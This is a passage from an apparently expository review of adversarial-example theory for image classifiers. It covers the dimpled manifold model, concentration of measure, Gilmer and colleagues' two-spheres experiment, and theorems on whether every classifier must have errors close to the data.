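The boundary can't be drawn in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, so they measured the average distance from the test images to a ResNet50's boundary during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. This matches the two phases but is weak evidence for dimples, because the boundary was already close to the images before training began, and the distance doesn't show the boundary's shape between them. A boundary that tilted or folded could produce the same curve.

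### Off-manifold attacks compared with chance

To test the model on natural images, Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder to estimate which directions lie along the image manifold. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into k numbers and rebuilds it from them. A small change to any one of these numbers moves the rebuilt image in one direction, and they treated the k resulting directions as the directions along the manifold. They then compared unrestricted attacks with attacks confined to directions on or off the manifold. The average L2 lengths below are their measurements, and the last column is what a flat boundary facing in a random direction would give.

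| Images | Directions on manifold | Unrestricted attack | Off-manifold attack | On-manifold attack | On-manifold ÷ unrestricted | Same ratio by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 0.300 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

An attacker who stays off the manifold needs a change barely longer than an unrestricted attacker's, while one who stays on it needs a change several times as long. This difference alone is not enough to support the model, because the √(n/k) rule predicts a similar increase for an attacker confined to equally few random directions. The increase from staying on the manifold is larger than the rule predicts only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST it is about half the predicted size, so the digit network was unusually sensitive to on-manifold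 changes.

Shamir and colleagues made a similar comparison by dividing the length of each unrestricted change by the length of its on-manifold part. The ratios were 3.68 for MNIST, 5.59 for CIFAR-10 and 5.5 for ImageNet. For random changes, the ratios would match those in the last column of the table. They suggest that MNIST differs because even a linear classifier can separate the digits well.

The on-manifold part also produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the scores. This adds little, because similar shares follow from that ratio. If the scores change linearly and the attack follows their slope, the on-manifold share is one divided by the square of the ratio, or about 7%, 3% and 3%. The natural-image experiments confirm that the easiest attacks leave the manifold, but they provide little evidence that networks' scores change especially steeply off it.

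The same caution applies to an earlier result. For their two circles, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured how many adversarial changes pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the data.

| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° | Random changes within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The figures are far above chance only at low codimension. With codimension 1, the perpendicular direction is also the straight line from one circle to the other, so those changes may lead towards real members of the other class.

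The estimated manifold also shows only roughly where real images lie. According to Shamir and colleagues, the rebuilt images differed from the originals by an average L2 distance of 2.1 for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, that is about 26 times the length of the unrestricted attack. The mean squared errors they report imply smaller distances, though still longer than the attacks on photographs. They treated the directions found at each rebuilt image as those of the original. For photographs, they trained each autoencoder on only two classes, such as planes and cars.

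These directions seem to capture real features of the objects pictured. An attack confined to them turned a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its wings. The off-manifold attack on the same picture produced faint noise around the plane.

### Errors on the manifold

Some adversarial examples stay on the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They also used images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, and trained generative models to approximate the manifold of each class in these datasets.

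They first attacked the pixels directly, then searched for the nearest image on the letter manifold by adjusting the shift, shear, scale and rotation. The search almost always led back to the original image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles. Here too, a random change would give a similar result. It would typically be within about 5 degrees of a right angle to those adjustments, because they have only six degrees of freedom in a space of 784 dimensions.

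Stutz and colleagues then changed the numbers from which the letters or the generative model's images were made, so that every altered image stayed on the known or estimated manifold. They still found errors. The misclassified images included an 8 that had lost its tail and a pullover that had lost its collar. Errors on the manifold were harder to find and usually required larger pixel changes.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but attacks on the pixels succeeded about as often as before. Success rates could hide an improvement if they were all near 100%, but for the faces, the average size of the change needed to fool the network led to the same conclusion. This is better evidence for the codimension argument than the angles are, because it shows directly that a network can make fewer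 errors on the data manifold while staying about as vulnerable just off it.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on realistic images that were not in the training set. For the approximated manifolds, this conclusion depends on the quality of the generative model. They acknowledge that some of their altered letters were not strictly on the true manifold, and that the face model was so poor that most of its altered faces were unrealistic.

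Salvatore and colleagues cite these results as a reason why leaving the manifold "can't be the full explanation" of adversarial examples. They are right if "adversarial examples" covers every small change that causes an error. But Shamir and colleagues had already accepted the distinction between on-manifold and off-manifold examples, and their on-manifold attacks needed changes several times as large as their unrestricted attacks did. On-manifold errors are a second problem and don't explain why the nearest errors are so close.

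### Does adversarial training only deepen the dimples?

Shamir and colleagues argue that adversarial training leaves most of the boundary unchanged. If an attacker moves an image a distance ε to reach the boundary and another ε beyond it, training on the result with its original label makes the dimple about 2ε deeper. The boundary must then turn more sharply between neighbouring images of different classes, which could explain why adversarially trained networks lose some accuracy. As off-manifold errors move farther away, on-manifold directions become relatively more useful to an attacker, which could explain why attacks on robust networks often resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues illustrate the deeper dimples with two networks trained from the same starting weights on a flat sheet in three dimensions, but they do not measure dimples around photographs.

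Two results from 2026 are relevant here, though neither study set out to test the model. Salvatore and colleagues found that random noise lies farther from the perceptual manifolds of robust networks than from those of standard networks. Because noise is far from the image manifold, this suggests that making a network robust changes its answers well beyond the dimples. Part of the difference may come from the study's probability threshold of 0.9. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% even to test images they classify correctly, so the search may have to go farther to reach 0.9 regardless of where the boundary is.

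Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary near images, which seems to conflict with the dimpled manifold model's prediction of sharper turns. Both could be true, because a deep dimple could be flat at the bottom and turn sharply only at its sides, away from the points the team measured.

Their count of directions is harder to reconcile with a boundary that has only shallow dimples. With ten classes, an image has at most nine other classes next to it. If each of those boundaries were a single flat sheet, their search would have found at most nine directions, but it found fifty for every image. The boundary around these images must therefore bend or fold much more than shallow dimples would.

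## Concentration of measure and the two-spheres experiment

Errors can also lie on the data manifold itself, close to the data. One explanation starts from how area and volume are distributed in high-dimensional shapes, and doesn't depend on how training forms the decision boundary.

### How fast a set grows

Let A be any set of points in a space with a distance and a probability distribution μ. The ε-expansion of A, written A_ε, consists of A and every point within distance ε of it. If A is a classifier's error set, A_ε contains the points the classifier already gets wrong and those an attacker can turn into errors with a change of size at most ε.

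The concentration function describes the slowest growth possible for a set that holds at least half of the probability:

α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ ½.

In other words, α(ε) is the most probability that can remain farther than ε from such a set. Concentration of measure means α(ε) is tiny even when ε is small. The uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 doesn't have this property. If A is the lower half of the interval, expanding A by 0.1 covers only 60% of the interval, so α(0.1) is 0.4. Mathematicians usually study a family of spaces, one for each dimension n, and ask whether α(ε) shrinks as n grows. On spheres it shrinks roughly like e^(−nε²/2).

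### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

The unit sphere in n dimensions is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin. If we call any one direction north, and a point's component in that direction its height, the equator is the set of points with height zero. *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions* (Klartag, 2026) gives a short proof that almost all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator when n is large.

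1. Pick a random point on the sphere and drop two of its coordinates, including the height. The other n − 2 coordinates are then spread evenly through a solid ball of radius 1.
2. If the height is at least s in either direction, the dropped coordinates account for at least s² of the total squared length, which is 1. The others must then lie in a smaller ball of radius √(1 − s²).
3. The volume of a ball in n − 2 dimensions is proportional to its radius raised to the power n − 2. The smaller ball therefore holds a share (1 − s²)^((n−2)/2) of the larger one.

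For a height of 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions, this share is 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.7%. At least 99.3% of the area therefore lies between heights −0.1 and 0.1. On a sphere in three dimensions, that band holds 10% of the area.

As with the random directions described earlier, a point's height is typically about 1/√n, whichever direction we call north. In many dimensions, the heights nearly follow a bell curve.

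*An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) gives formulas for solid balls that show the same effect. A ball of volume 1 in 3,072 dimensions has a radius of about 13.4, yet about 96% of its volume lies within 0.5 of any given flat cut through the centre. Most of the volume is still near the surface, because a typical point's 3,072 small coordinates together put it about 13.4 from the centre.

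Now take the half-sphere at or below the equator and expand it by ε. The expansion adds a band just above the equator, which holds nearly all of the northern half. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use a known lower limit on the share of the sphere that the expanded set covers:

1 − √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2).

This formula uses distance along the surface. Straight-line distances are slightly shorter, so the limit holds for them too. The table compares the limit for ε = 0.1 with the actual share, calculated from the distribution of heights.

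| Dimensions (n) | Guaranteed share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 61% |
| 100 | 62% | 84% |
| 500 | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.92% |
| 3,072 | All but 1.3 in 10 million | All but 1.5 in 100 million |

In 10 dimensions the formula is uninformative, because the half-sphere already covers 50% of the sphere before it is expanded. In 1,000 dimensions, fewer than one point in a thousand lies more than 0.1 from the half-sphere.

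### Why caps grow the least

A classifier's errors need not form a half-sphere, but the isoperimetric inequality, which Paul Lévy proved for the sphere, extends the calculation to sets of any shape. Among all sets that hold a given share of the sphere, a cap (the part on one side of a flat cut) has the smallest ε-expansion for every ε. A half-sphere is the cap that holds exactly half, so the last column of the table is also 1 − α(0.1).

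Expanding a region on a globe by a very small distance adds a thin strip along its border, so among regions of equal area, the one with the shortest border grows least. That region is a circular cap. Many scattered islands with the same total area have a much longer border and grow faster. If a classifier's errors on a sphere formed scattered pockets, they would be closer to a typical point than a single cap of the same total size.

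The full inequality takes some work to prove, but Klartag derives concentration of measure more simply, using a method due to Gromov and Milman. Let A hold at least half of the sphere, and let B be the set of points at least ε away from A.

1. The straight line from a point of A to a point of B is at least ε long, so it cuts through the inside of the ball. By Pythagoras's theorem, its midpoint is at most √(1 − ε²/4) from the centre.
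2. All these midpoints therefore fit in a ball of that radius, which holds a share (1 − ε²/4)^(n/2) of the unit ball's volume.
3. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a basic result about volumes, implies that the set of midpoints has at least the geometric mean of the volumes of A and B. (A and B are surfaces, so the proof first thickens them slightly towards the centre.)
4. Since A is large and the set of midpoints is tiny, B must be tiny too. Its share is at most about e^(−nε²/4), up to a constant factor.

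This is weaker than the half-sphere limit, but it shows where the exponential comes from. Two sets on a sphere can't both be large and far apart, because there would be too little room for the points midway between them.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues built a classification problem to test whether this geometry affects trained networks. Each data point lies with equal probability on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which one. The true class of every point is known exactly, and so is the best boundary, a sphere of radius 1.15 midway between the two.

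They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points in 500 dimensions, without using any point twice. They then tested it on 10 million new random points from each sphere, and it classified all 20 million correctly.

To look for errors that random sampling had missed, "Adversarial Spheres" uses an attack that stays on the sphere. Each step moves the point in a direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, then rescales the point to its original length. Every point the attack reaches has the same true class as the starting point and is just as likely to occur in the data. An error found this way therefore counts as an adversarial example under all three definitions, and it can't be explained by directions that lead off the manifold.

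The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, much closer than any training example. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. Even with about 25 million training points on the inner sphere, the nearest one to a new point would typically be about 1.24 away.

An attacker can fool the network without leaving the sphere, which is the data manifold here, but leaving it allows an even smaller change. Gilmer and colleagues searched between the two spheres for the nearest point that the network classified as belonging to the outer sphere. On average, it was 0.08 from the starting point, about half the 0.15 it would be with the best boundary.

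Plots of the decision boundary show why random sampling missed these errors. In a flat slice through two random directions, the boundary was close to the ideal circle. In slices that included a direction found by the attack, it was badly distorted, and the network confidently classified some points more than 2 units from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere. In one slice through two such directions, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. The distorted slices make up a vanishingly small part of the space, so random points almost never land near them.

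Below 100 dimensions, the attack, which ran for 1,000 steps from each of 100 starting points, eventually stopped finding errors during training. Gilmer and colleagues note that a failed attack does not prove that there are no errors. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7. In 500 dimensions, it settled at about 0.18, even though the network's average loss on new data fell below 10⁻⁹.

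### From an error rate to a distance

They also proved that if a classifier gets a share μ(E) of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance d(E) from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n.

The top line, a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, is 2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 5.20 for one in 10 million. The result follows from the isoperimetric inequality in three steps.

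1. Replace the error set with a cap of the same area. For every distance ε, the cap leaves at least as many points more than ε away as the original set did. The average distance can therefore only grow, so d(E) is at most the average distance to the cap.
2. Heights on the sphere follow nearly a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n. A cap that holds a share μ(E) of the area must therefore begin at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n.
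3. A random point has an average height of zero and is usually within a few multiples of 1/√n of the equator. Its average distance to the cap is therefore close to the height at which the cap begins.

No step uses the classifier's design or the way it was trained. The table gives the greatest average distance that each error rate allows.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
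|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.138 | 0.056 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.191 | 0.077 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.094 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance to the nearest one. Each further increase of the same size requires cutting the error rate by a far larger factor than the last.

The same inequality limits how far misclassified points can be from correctly classified ones. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the average distance from a misclassified point to the nearest correctly classified one is at most 0.015. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are not a special kind of error on this data, because almost any error lies very close to a point that the classifier gets right. They see no hope here of finding a feature that shows an attacker has tampered with a point.

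To compare the theorem with real networks, the researchers trained three network designs, from a very simple one to one with eight hidden layers and 29 million adjustable numbers, on five sizes of training set each. They then measured each network's error rate on the inner sphere and the average distance from a point there to the nearest error. All the measurements lay close to the curve for caps, so the networks' errors were about as far from typical points as their error rates allowed. The errors of the digit network described earlier were about five times closer than its error rate required.

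This comparison covers only networks, or stages of training, with enough errors to count. The fully trained network in the first experiment seems to have errors closer than the theorem requires. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would hold about 3 in 100,000 points of the inner sphere, which would have produced around 270 errors among the 10 million test points there, but the network made none. If its error rate was one in 10 million, the errors could have been 0.23 away on average, and farther if the rate was lower. The theorem therefore explains why this network's errors had to be fairly close, but some of the closeness comes from the shape of its boundary.

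*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry" rather than a proof about real images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere.

### A boundary that is wrong along most axes

The simplest of the three designs allows an exact description of the boundary. In this "quadratic network", each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The network adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number and adds a constant. After a suitable rotation of the axes, its boundary consists of the points where

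a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

with z₁ to z₅₀₀ as the rotated coordinates. This is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that extends 1/√aⱼ from the centre along axis j. To separate the two spheres perfectly, it must extend between 1 and 1.3 along every axis, so every aⱼ must lie between 0.592 and 1. If just one aⱼ is greater than 1, the ellipsoid dips inside the inner sphere along that axis and the network misclassifies the points there.

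When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on an unlimited supply of new points, all 500 values ended up in the correct range. The network therefore makes no errors on either sphere, and no attack that stays on the spheres can succeed. When they trained it on a fixed set of points instead, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of the 500 values were outside the correct range.

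The paper gives two pairs of figures for networks trained on a fixed set of points: 394 wrong axes with an estimated error rate of about 10⁻¹¹, and 325 wrong axes with an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. These seem to come from separate runs. The paper mentions training sets of 100,000 and a million points, and the run with fewer wrong axes probably used the larger one.

A network can be wrong along every axis and still classify almost every point correctly. Suppose, for example, that half of the aⱼ are 0.3 and the other half are 1.3, so that all 500 are outside the correct range.

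- A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of axes. The sum is therefore about ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 1.3 = 0.8, which is below 1, so the network classifies the point correctly.
- On the outer sphere, every squared length is 1.69 times as large. The sum is about 1.35, which is above 1, so the network is right again.
- For an error on the inner sphere, the axes with the larger value must hold more than 70% of the squared length. This share has a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points, so a random point has roughly a 1 in 50 billion chance of being an error.
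- An attacker can shift the squared length from one group to the other deliberately. Going from 50% to 70% requires turning the point by only about 12 degrees, a distance of about 0.21.

The errors on different axes cancel for a typical point, and high dimension makes the cancellation reliable. A cap with the same area would be about 0.29 from a typical point, so this ellipsoid's errors are also closer than its error rate requires. The first network's errors may have been closer than necessary for a similar reason, though nobody has a simple formula for its boundary.

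The published error rates for quadratic networks are estimates, because the errors are too rare to count. Gilmer and colleagues approximated the sum with a bell curve, and warned that this may be inaccurate for such rare events. In the example above, their formula gives about 2 in a billion, around 100 times too high. The conclusion that the errors are extremely rare doesn't depend on the exact figure.

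Training can move a network away from a perfect solution while every ordinary measure of its performance improves. In another run, the quadratic network started with all 500 values in the correct range, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps of further training. The average loss on test data kept falling while the worst-case loss rose sharply. This happens because training lowers the average loss by making the network more confident on sampled points it already classifies correctly, and the samples almost never include a point that is misclassified because a value has left the correct range.

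A network can also look perfect when it is too small to classify every point correctly. With 1,000 hidden units in 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network's output cannot depend on at least half of the axes, so it misclassifies points on the outer sphere that lie along them. Yet its estimated error rate was 10⁻⁹ on the outer sphere and 10⁻²¹ on the inner one. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a network may need to be much larger to make no errors than to make extremely few.

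### Classifiers with no errors

On this data, a typical point is close to an error even when errors are rare, but a classifier need not make any errors. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) notes that the two spheres are perfectly separable. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre, with a cutoff at 1.15, classifies every data point correctly, even after any change shorter than 0.15. The theorem does not restrict this classifier because it makes no errors on the spheres.

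Other methods can come close with fairly little data. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) use the fact that distances between random points in high dimensions hardly vary. Two points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, a point on each sphere 1.64 apart, and two points on the outer sphere 1.84 apart. They link every pair of points closer than about 1.49. This links nearly all the inner points to one another but leaves the outer points with almost no links, so a new point's links show which sphere it is on.

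They proved that this classifier withstands changes of up to 0.0375, except on a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is consistent with Gilmer and colleagues' theorem, which allows errors to be farther away if they are rare enough. But the guarantee covers only a quarter of the distance to the best boundary, and 500 dimensions are too few for the argument to work exactly, because about 0.7% of inner pairs would still be too far apart to be linked.

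The nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the spheres because of these same distances, although it worked well on Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's parallel squares. A point on the outer sphere is usually closer to the inner training points than to the outer ones, so the classifier gives it the wrong label. A method's robustness can depend as much on the shape of the data as on the number of dimensions.

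Ordinary networks may find this problem unusually awkward because a point's class depends only on its distance from the centre, not its direction. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann, 2021) studies a related failure that Nagarajan and Kolter had found. A network trained on two spheres classified new random points well. But when the researchers moved each training point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere, which changed its correct class, the network still gave every one its old label.

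Bachmann and colleagues traced this to the output bias, a constant that the network adds to its final score. Without any such constants, doubling the length of an input doubles the score, so every point in the same direction gets the same label. If the output bias is too small, a network can fit the training points by their directions instead of their lengths. For very wide networks, they proved that accuracy on the moved points can only be zero, the share belonging to one class, or 100%, and that it jumps from one value to the next as the training set grows. In their experiments with spheres of radius 1 and 1.11 in 100 dimensions, either more data or a larger output bias raised this accuracy to 100%.

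They conclude that the failure comes from this unusual data and does not reveal a deeper flaw in neural networks. Their explanation doesn't directly cover Gilmer and colleagues' errors, which remained after training on 50 million points. But those errors also show a network responding to direction when only length should matter, since the attack never changes a point's length. The quadratic network suits the task better because it adds up squares, as the formula for length does. With unlimited data, it learned a boundary with no errors.

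## The argument that every classifier must have nearby errors

Gilmer and colleagues' theorem does not apply to a classifier of the two spheres that makes no mistakes. Two arguments extend the claim beyond spheres, and the second also covers perfect classifiers. The error-set argument assumes that the classifier makes some mistakes and shows that most inputs lie close to a misclassified one. The partition argument assumes only that a classifier divides the input space into labelled regions, and shows that most inputs lie close to a region with another label.

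### Starting from existing mistakes

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* gives the error-set argument for any data distribution with strong enough concentration of measure. It uses the concentration function α(ε), which is the largest probability that can lie farther than ε from a set with probability at least 1/2. Suppose the error set E has probability μ(E) greater than α(b₁) for some distance b₁.

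1. Let S be the set of inputs farther than b₁ from every error, and suppose that S holds at least half of the probability.
2. All but at most α(b₁) of the probability then lies within b₁ of S.
3. Since E holds more than α(b₁), some error must lie within b₁ of a point of S. That contradicts the definition of S, so S holds less than half, and more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
4. The b₁-expansion of E therefore holds more than half of the probability. Expanding it by a further distance b₂ covers all but at most α(b₂).

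For data spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, α(ε) is at most e^(−πε²), however many dimensions the cube has. If a classifier has a 1% error rate, more than half of all inputs lie within about 1.21 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 2.42. With an error rate of one in a million, these distances rise only to 2.10 and 3.31. For comparison, two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are typically 22.6 apart.

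This proof needs only an upper limit on α(ε), not an isoperimetric inequality that identifies the slowest-growing set, so it works for many distributions. These include uniform distributions over a sphere or a solid ball, normal distributions, random permutations, and any input whose parts are independent of one another, with distance counted as the number of parts changed. However, the distances it gives are somewhat longer than necessary. Diochnos and colleagues calculated sharper figures for random strings of n bits, where the slowest-growing sets are known. An attacker can raise a 1% error rate to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits, and to 99% by flipping about 2.34√n. For a string of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips.

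The attacker is sure to reach a mistake, though its true class may differ from the original's.

### Starting from the division of space

Shafahi and colleagues proved a version of the partition argument for images in the cube. Suppose the images of class c have a density of at most U_c everywhere, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. Suppose also that the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the cube. Then, with probability at least

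1 − U_c × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random image of class c is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label. The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, a typo that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.

The proof takes the isoperimetric inequality for bell curves and transfers it to the cube.

1. Draw n independent values from a standard bell curve. By the inequality, a set that holds at least half of the probability holds at least Φ(r) after an expansion by r.
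2. Replace each value t by Φ(t), the share of the bell curve below it. The new values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so together they make a random point of the cube.
3. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The replacement therefore shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5.
4. Let A be a set that fills at least half of the cube, and let B be the set of bell-curve points that land in A. B holds at least half of the probability, so its expansion by √(2π)ε holds at least Φ(√(2π)ε). Every point of that expansion lands within ε of A, so A_ε fills at least Φ(√(2π)ε) of the cube.
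5. By a standard limit on the tail of a bell curve, the part of the cube outside A_ε has a volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε).
6. Now let A be everything that the classifier does not label c. The points outside A_ε are the safe ones, which have the label c and are more than ε from any other label. Since the density of class c is at most U_c, the share of its images that are safe is at most U_c times this volume.

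With evenly spread data, U_c is 1. At ε = 1 the last term is 0.7%, so over 99% of the class is misclassified or within distance 1 of another label. In 3,072 dimensions the cube's diagonal is about 55. A change of length 1, spread evenly across all the values, shifts each one by less than five brightness steps.

This example is less striking than it sounds, because if a class covers the whole cube evenly, a classifier that gives its label to at most half of the cube must misclassify at least half of the class. A more sensible example has ten classes that divide the cube equally without overlapping, so U_c is 10. The formula then guarantees only 93%. But if the classifier's region for the class also fills a tenth of the cube, its complement fills nine tenths rather than just half, and using that in step 4 raises the guarantee to 99.9%.

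Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem to attackers who want a particular wrong label. In their proof, they first expand the region with that label until it fills more than half of the cube, then expand it again as before. For a label that covers at least a tenth of the cube, the first expansion adds only about 0.86 to the distance, in any number of dimensions.

### Images generated from Gaussian noise

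Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns d random numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve, into an image, as many image-generating networks do. They also assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest case, moving the random numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some fixed L. They make no assumption about the density of the images, which can form a thin manifold with no volume.

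Each label's region in image space corresponds to a region in the space of random numbers, where the inequality for bell curves applies directly. If no label covers more than half of the images, a share of at least

1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²))

lie within η of another generated image with a different label. At η = 2L, this is 83%. If the generator's images are about as long on average as its inputs, their typical length is about √d. With L = 1, the change is then 20% of the length of an image when d is 100, but only 2% when d is 10,000.

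These changes are all on-manifold, because the altered image also comes from the generator. Fawzi and colleagues proved that attacks off the manifold need not be much easier. Suppose a classifier first replaces its input with the nearest generated image and labels that. An altered input is at least as close to its replacement as to the original, so the replacement is at most twice as far from the original as the altered input is. To fool this classifier, an unrestricted change must therefore be at least half as large as the smallest on-manifold change that fools it. Real networks are much weaker off the manifold, but geometry does not force this on every classifier.

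They compared their limit with trained networks, using a generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. The figures below, for CIFAR-10, give the length of change that is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of a typical image's length.

| Attack | Limit for any classifier | Ordinary Wide ResNet | Adversarially trained Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-manifold | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
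| Unrestricted | 10% | 0.020% | 0.20% |

The theorem allows a classifier 500 times as robust as the ordinary network, so it cannot explain why that network's errors are so close. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. Fawzi and colleagues avoided that estimate by measuring changes in the random numbers instead. The limit was then 1.6%, and the two networks' figures were 0.30% and 0.36%.

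### Testing the premises on the cube

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem depends most on U_c, its limit on a class's density. If a class occupies only a fraction v of the cube, U_c is at least 1/v, and a larger U_c increases the distance within which the theorem guarantees an error.

| U_c | Distance that covers 99% of the class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10¹⁰ | 2.8 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 8.6 |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 27 |

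The distance grows slowly with U_c, but U_c can easily be enormous in many dimensions. If each of the 3,072 values in a class's images varies evenly over only half of its range, U_c is 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The theorem then covers 99% of the class only at a distance of 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of static.

Even when the guarantee is useless, a robust classifier may not exist. If every class were spread evenly over that same smaller cube, the proof would work inside it with all distances halved. Robustness becomes possible when the classes occupy small regions that are far apart. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that if each class has nearly all its probability in a set of its own, and hardly any within 2ε of the other classes' sets, some classifier withstands almost all changes of up to ε.

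They also constructed an example on a sphere of radius 1. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class rises without limit towards the fixed point, so Shafahi and colleagues' version of the theorem for spheres guarantees nothing. When the sphere has many dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies about 1.57 from the fixed point, measured along the surface, so a boundary 0.8 from that point would be at least 0.7 from nearly every image of either class.

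If images lie on a manifold with no volume, U_c is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every value, which gives the data some volume, and then applying the theorem to the noisy images. This makes U_c finite, but the distance in the theorem may still be too large to be useful. For a class clustered around a single image, noise of up to 0.1 in either direction gives a U_c of about 10²¹⁴⁷, and the theorem covers 99% of the noisy copies only at a distance of about 40.

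The theorem also assumes that every input gets a label. A classifier that can answer "don't know" could reserve its class labels for small regions around real images, and an attacker might then find no wrong class nearby. But Shafahi and colleagues note that the attacker could easily push images into the "don't know" region. If that counts as a failure, "don't know" is just another label and the theorem still applies.

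The requirement that a label cover at most half of the cube is easy to meet, since at most one label can cover more than half. If a classifier labeled nearly all images of static "cat", the theorem would not apply to the cat class, but the other nine classes of CIFAR-10 would still meet the requirement.

Whether the guaranteed distance counts as small depends partly on vision, and the theorem does not specify whether an attacker would need to change a few values a lot or all of them slightly. For attacks that change only a few values, Shafahi and colleagues proved a separate bound, 1 − 2U_c e^(−k²/n), where k is the number of values changed. With U_c = 1, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough to produce errors on 99% of the class.

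The theorem is weak for L∞ changes. Its bound is the same as for L2, but an L∞ change larger than 1 is never useful, and at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031 the formula gives a negative probability. Shafahi and colleagues found that this weakness is not just a flaw in the proof. If a classifier labels images by whether a single value is above or below ½, an L∞ attacker with a limit of 0.031 can change its answer on only about 6% of evenly spread images, however many dimensions there are. The guarantee improves when a label covers little of the cube. If the label covers one thousandth of it, and the class fills exactly that region evenly, at least 23% of the class is within 0.031 of another label.

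Shafahi and colleagues mention two other possible ways around the argument. One is to reduce the number of dimensions before classifying, for instance by compressing the image. This could help if it neither reduces accuracy nor raises the density limit much. The other is that nearby errors might exist but take too long to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) rules this out when the parts of an input are independent and the error rate is not negligible, by showing that an attacker can find the errors in time that grows only as a power of the number of parts.

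### The true labelling is also a classifier

The partition argument also applies to the true labelling, which divides the cube into regions too, because it doesn't depend on an attacker trying to cause a mistake. If ten true classes divide the cube equally, 99.9% of the images in each class lie within distance 1 of an image that belongs to another class. If an attacker makes such a change to an image of a cat, it becomes an image of something else, and the classifier is right to change its answer.

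The strongest objection to using the argument as an explanation of adversarial examples is that people's judgements of photographs stay the same under changes that fool networks. If the theorem implied a change of class at those distances, it would imply one for human judgement too, so at least one of its premises must fail for photographs.

Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision withstands small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs. With 100 inputs, the limit of 10% of an image's length is loose enough to be compatible with human vision.

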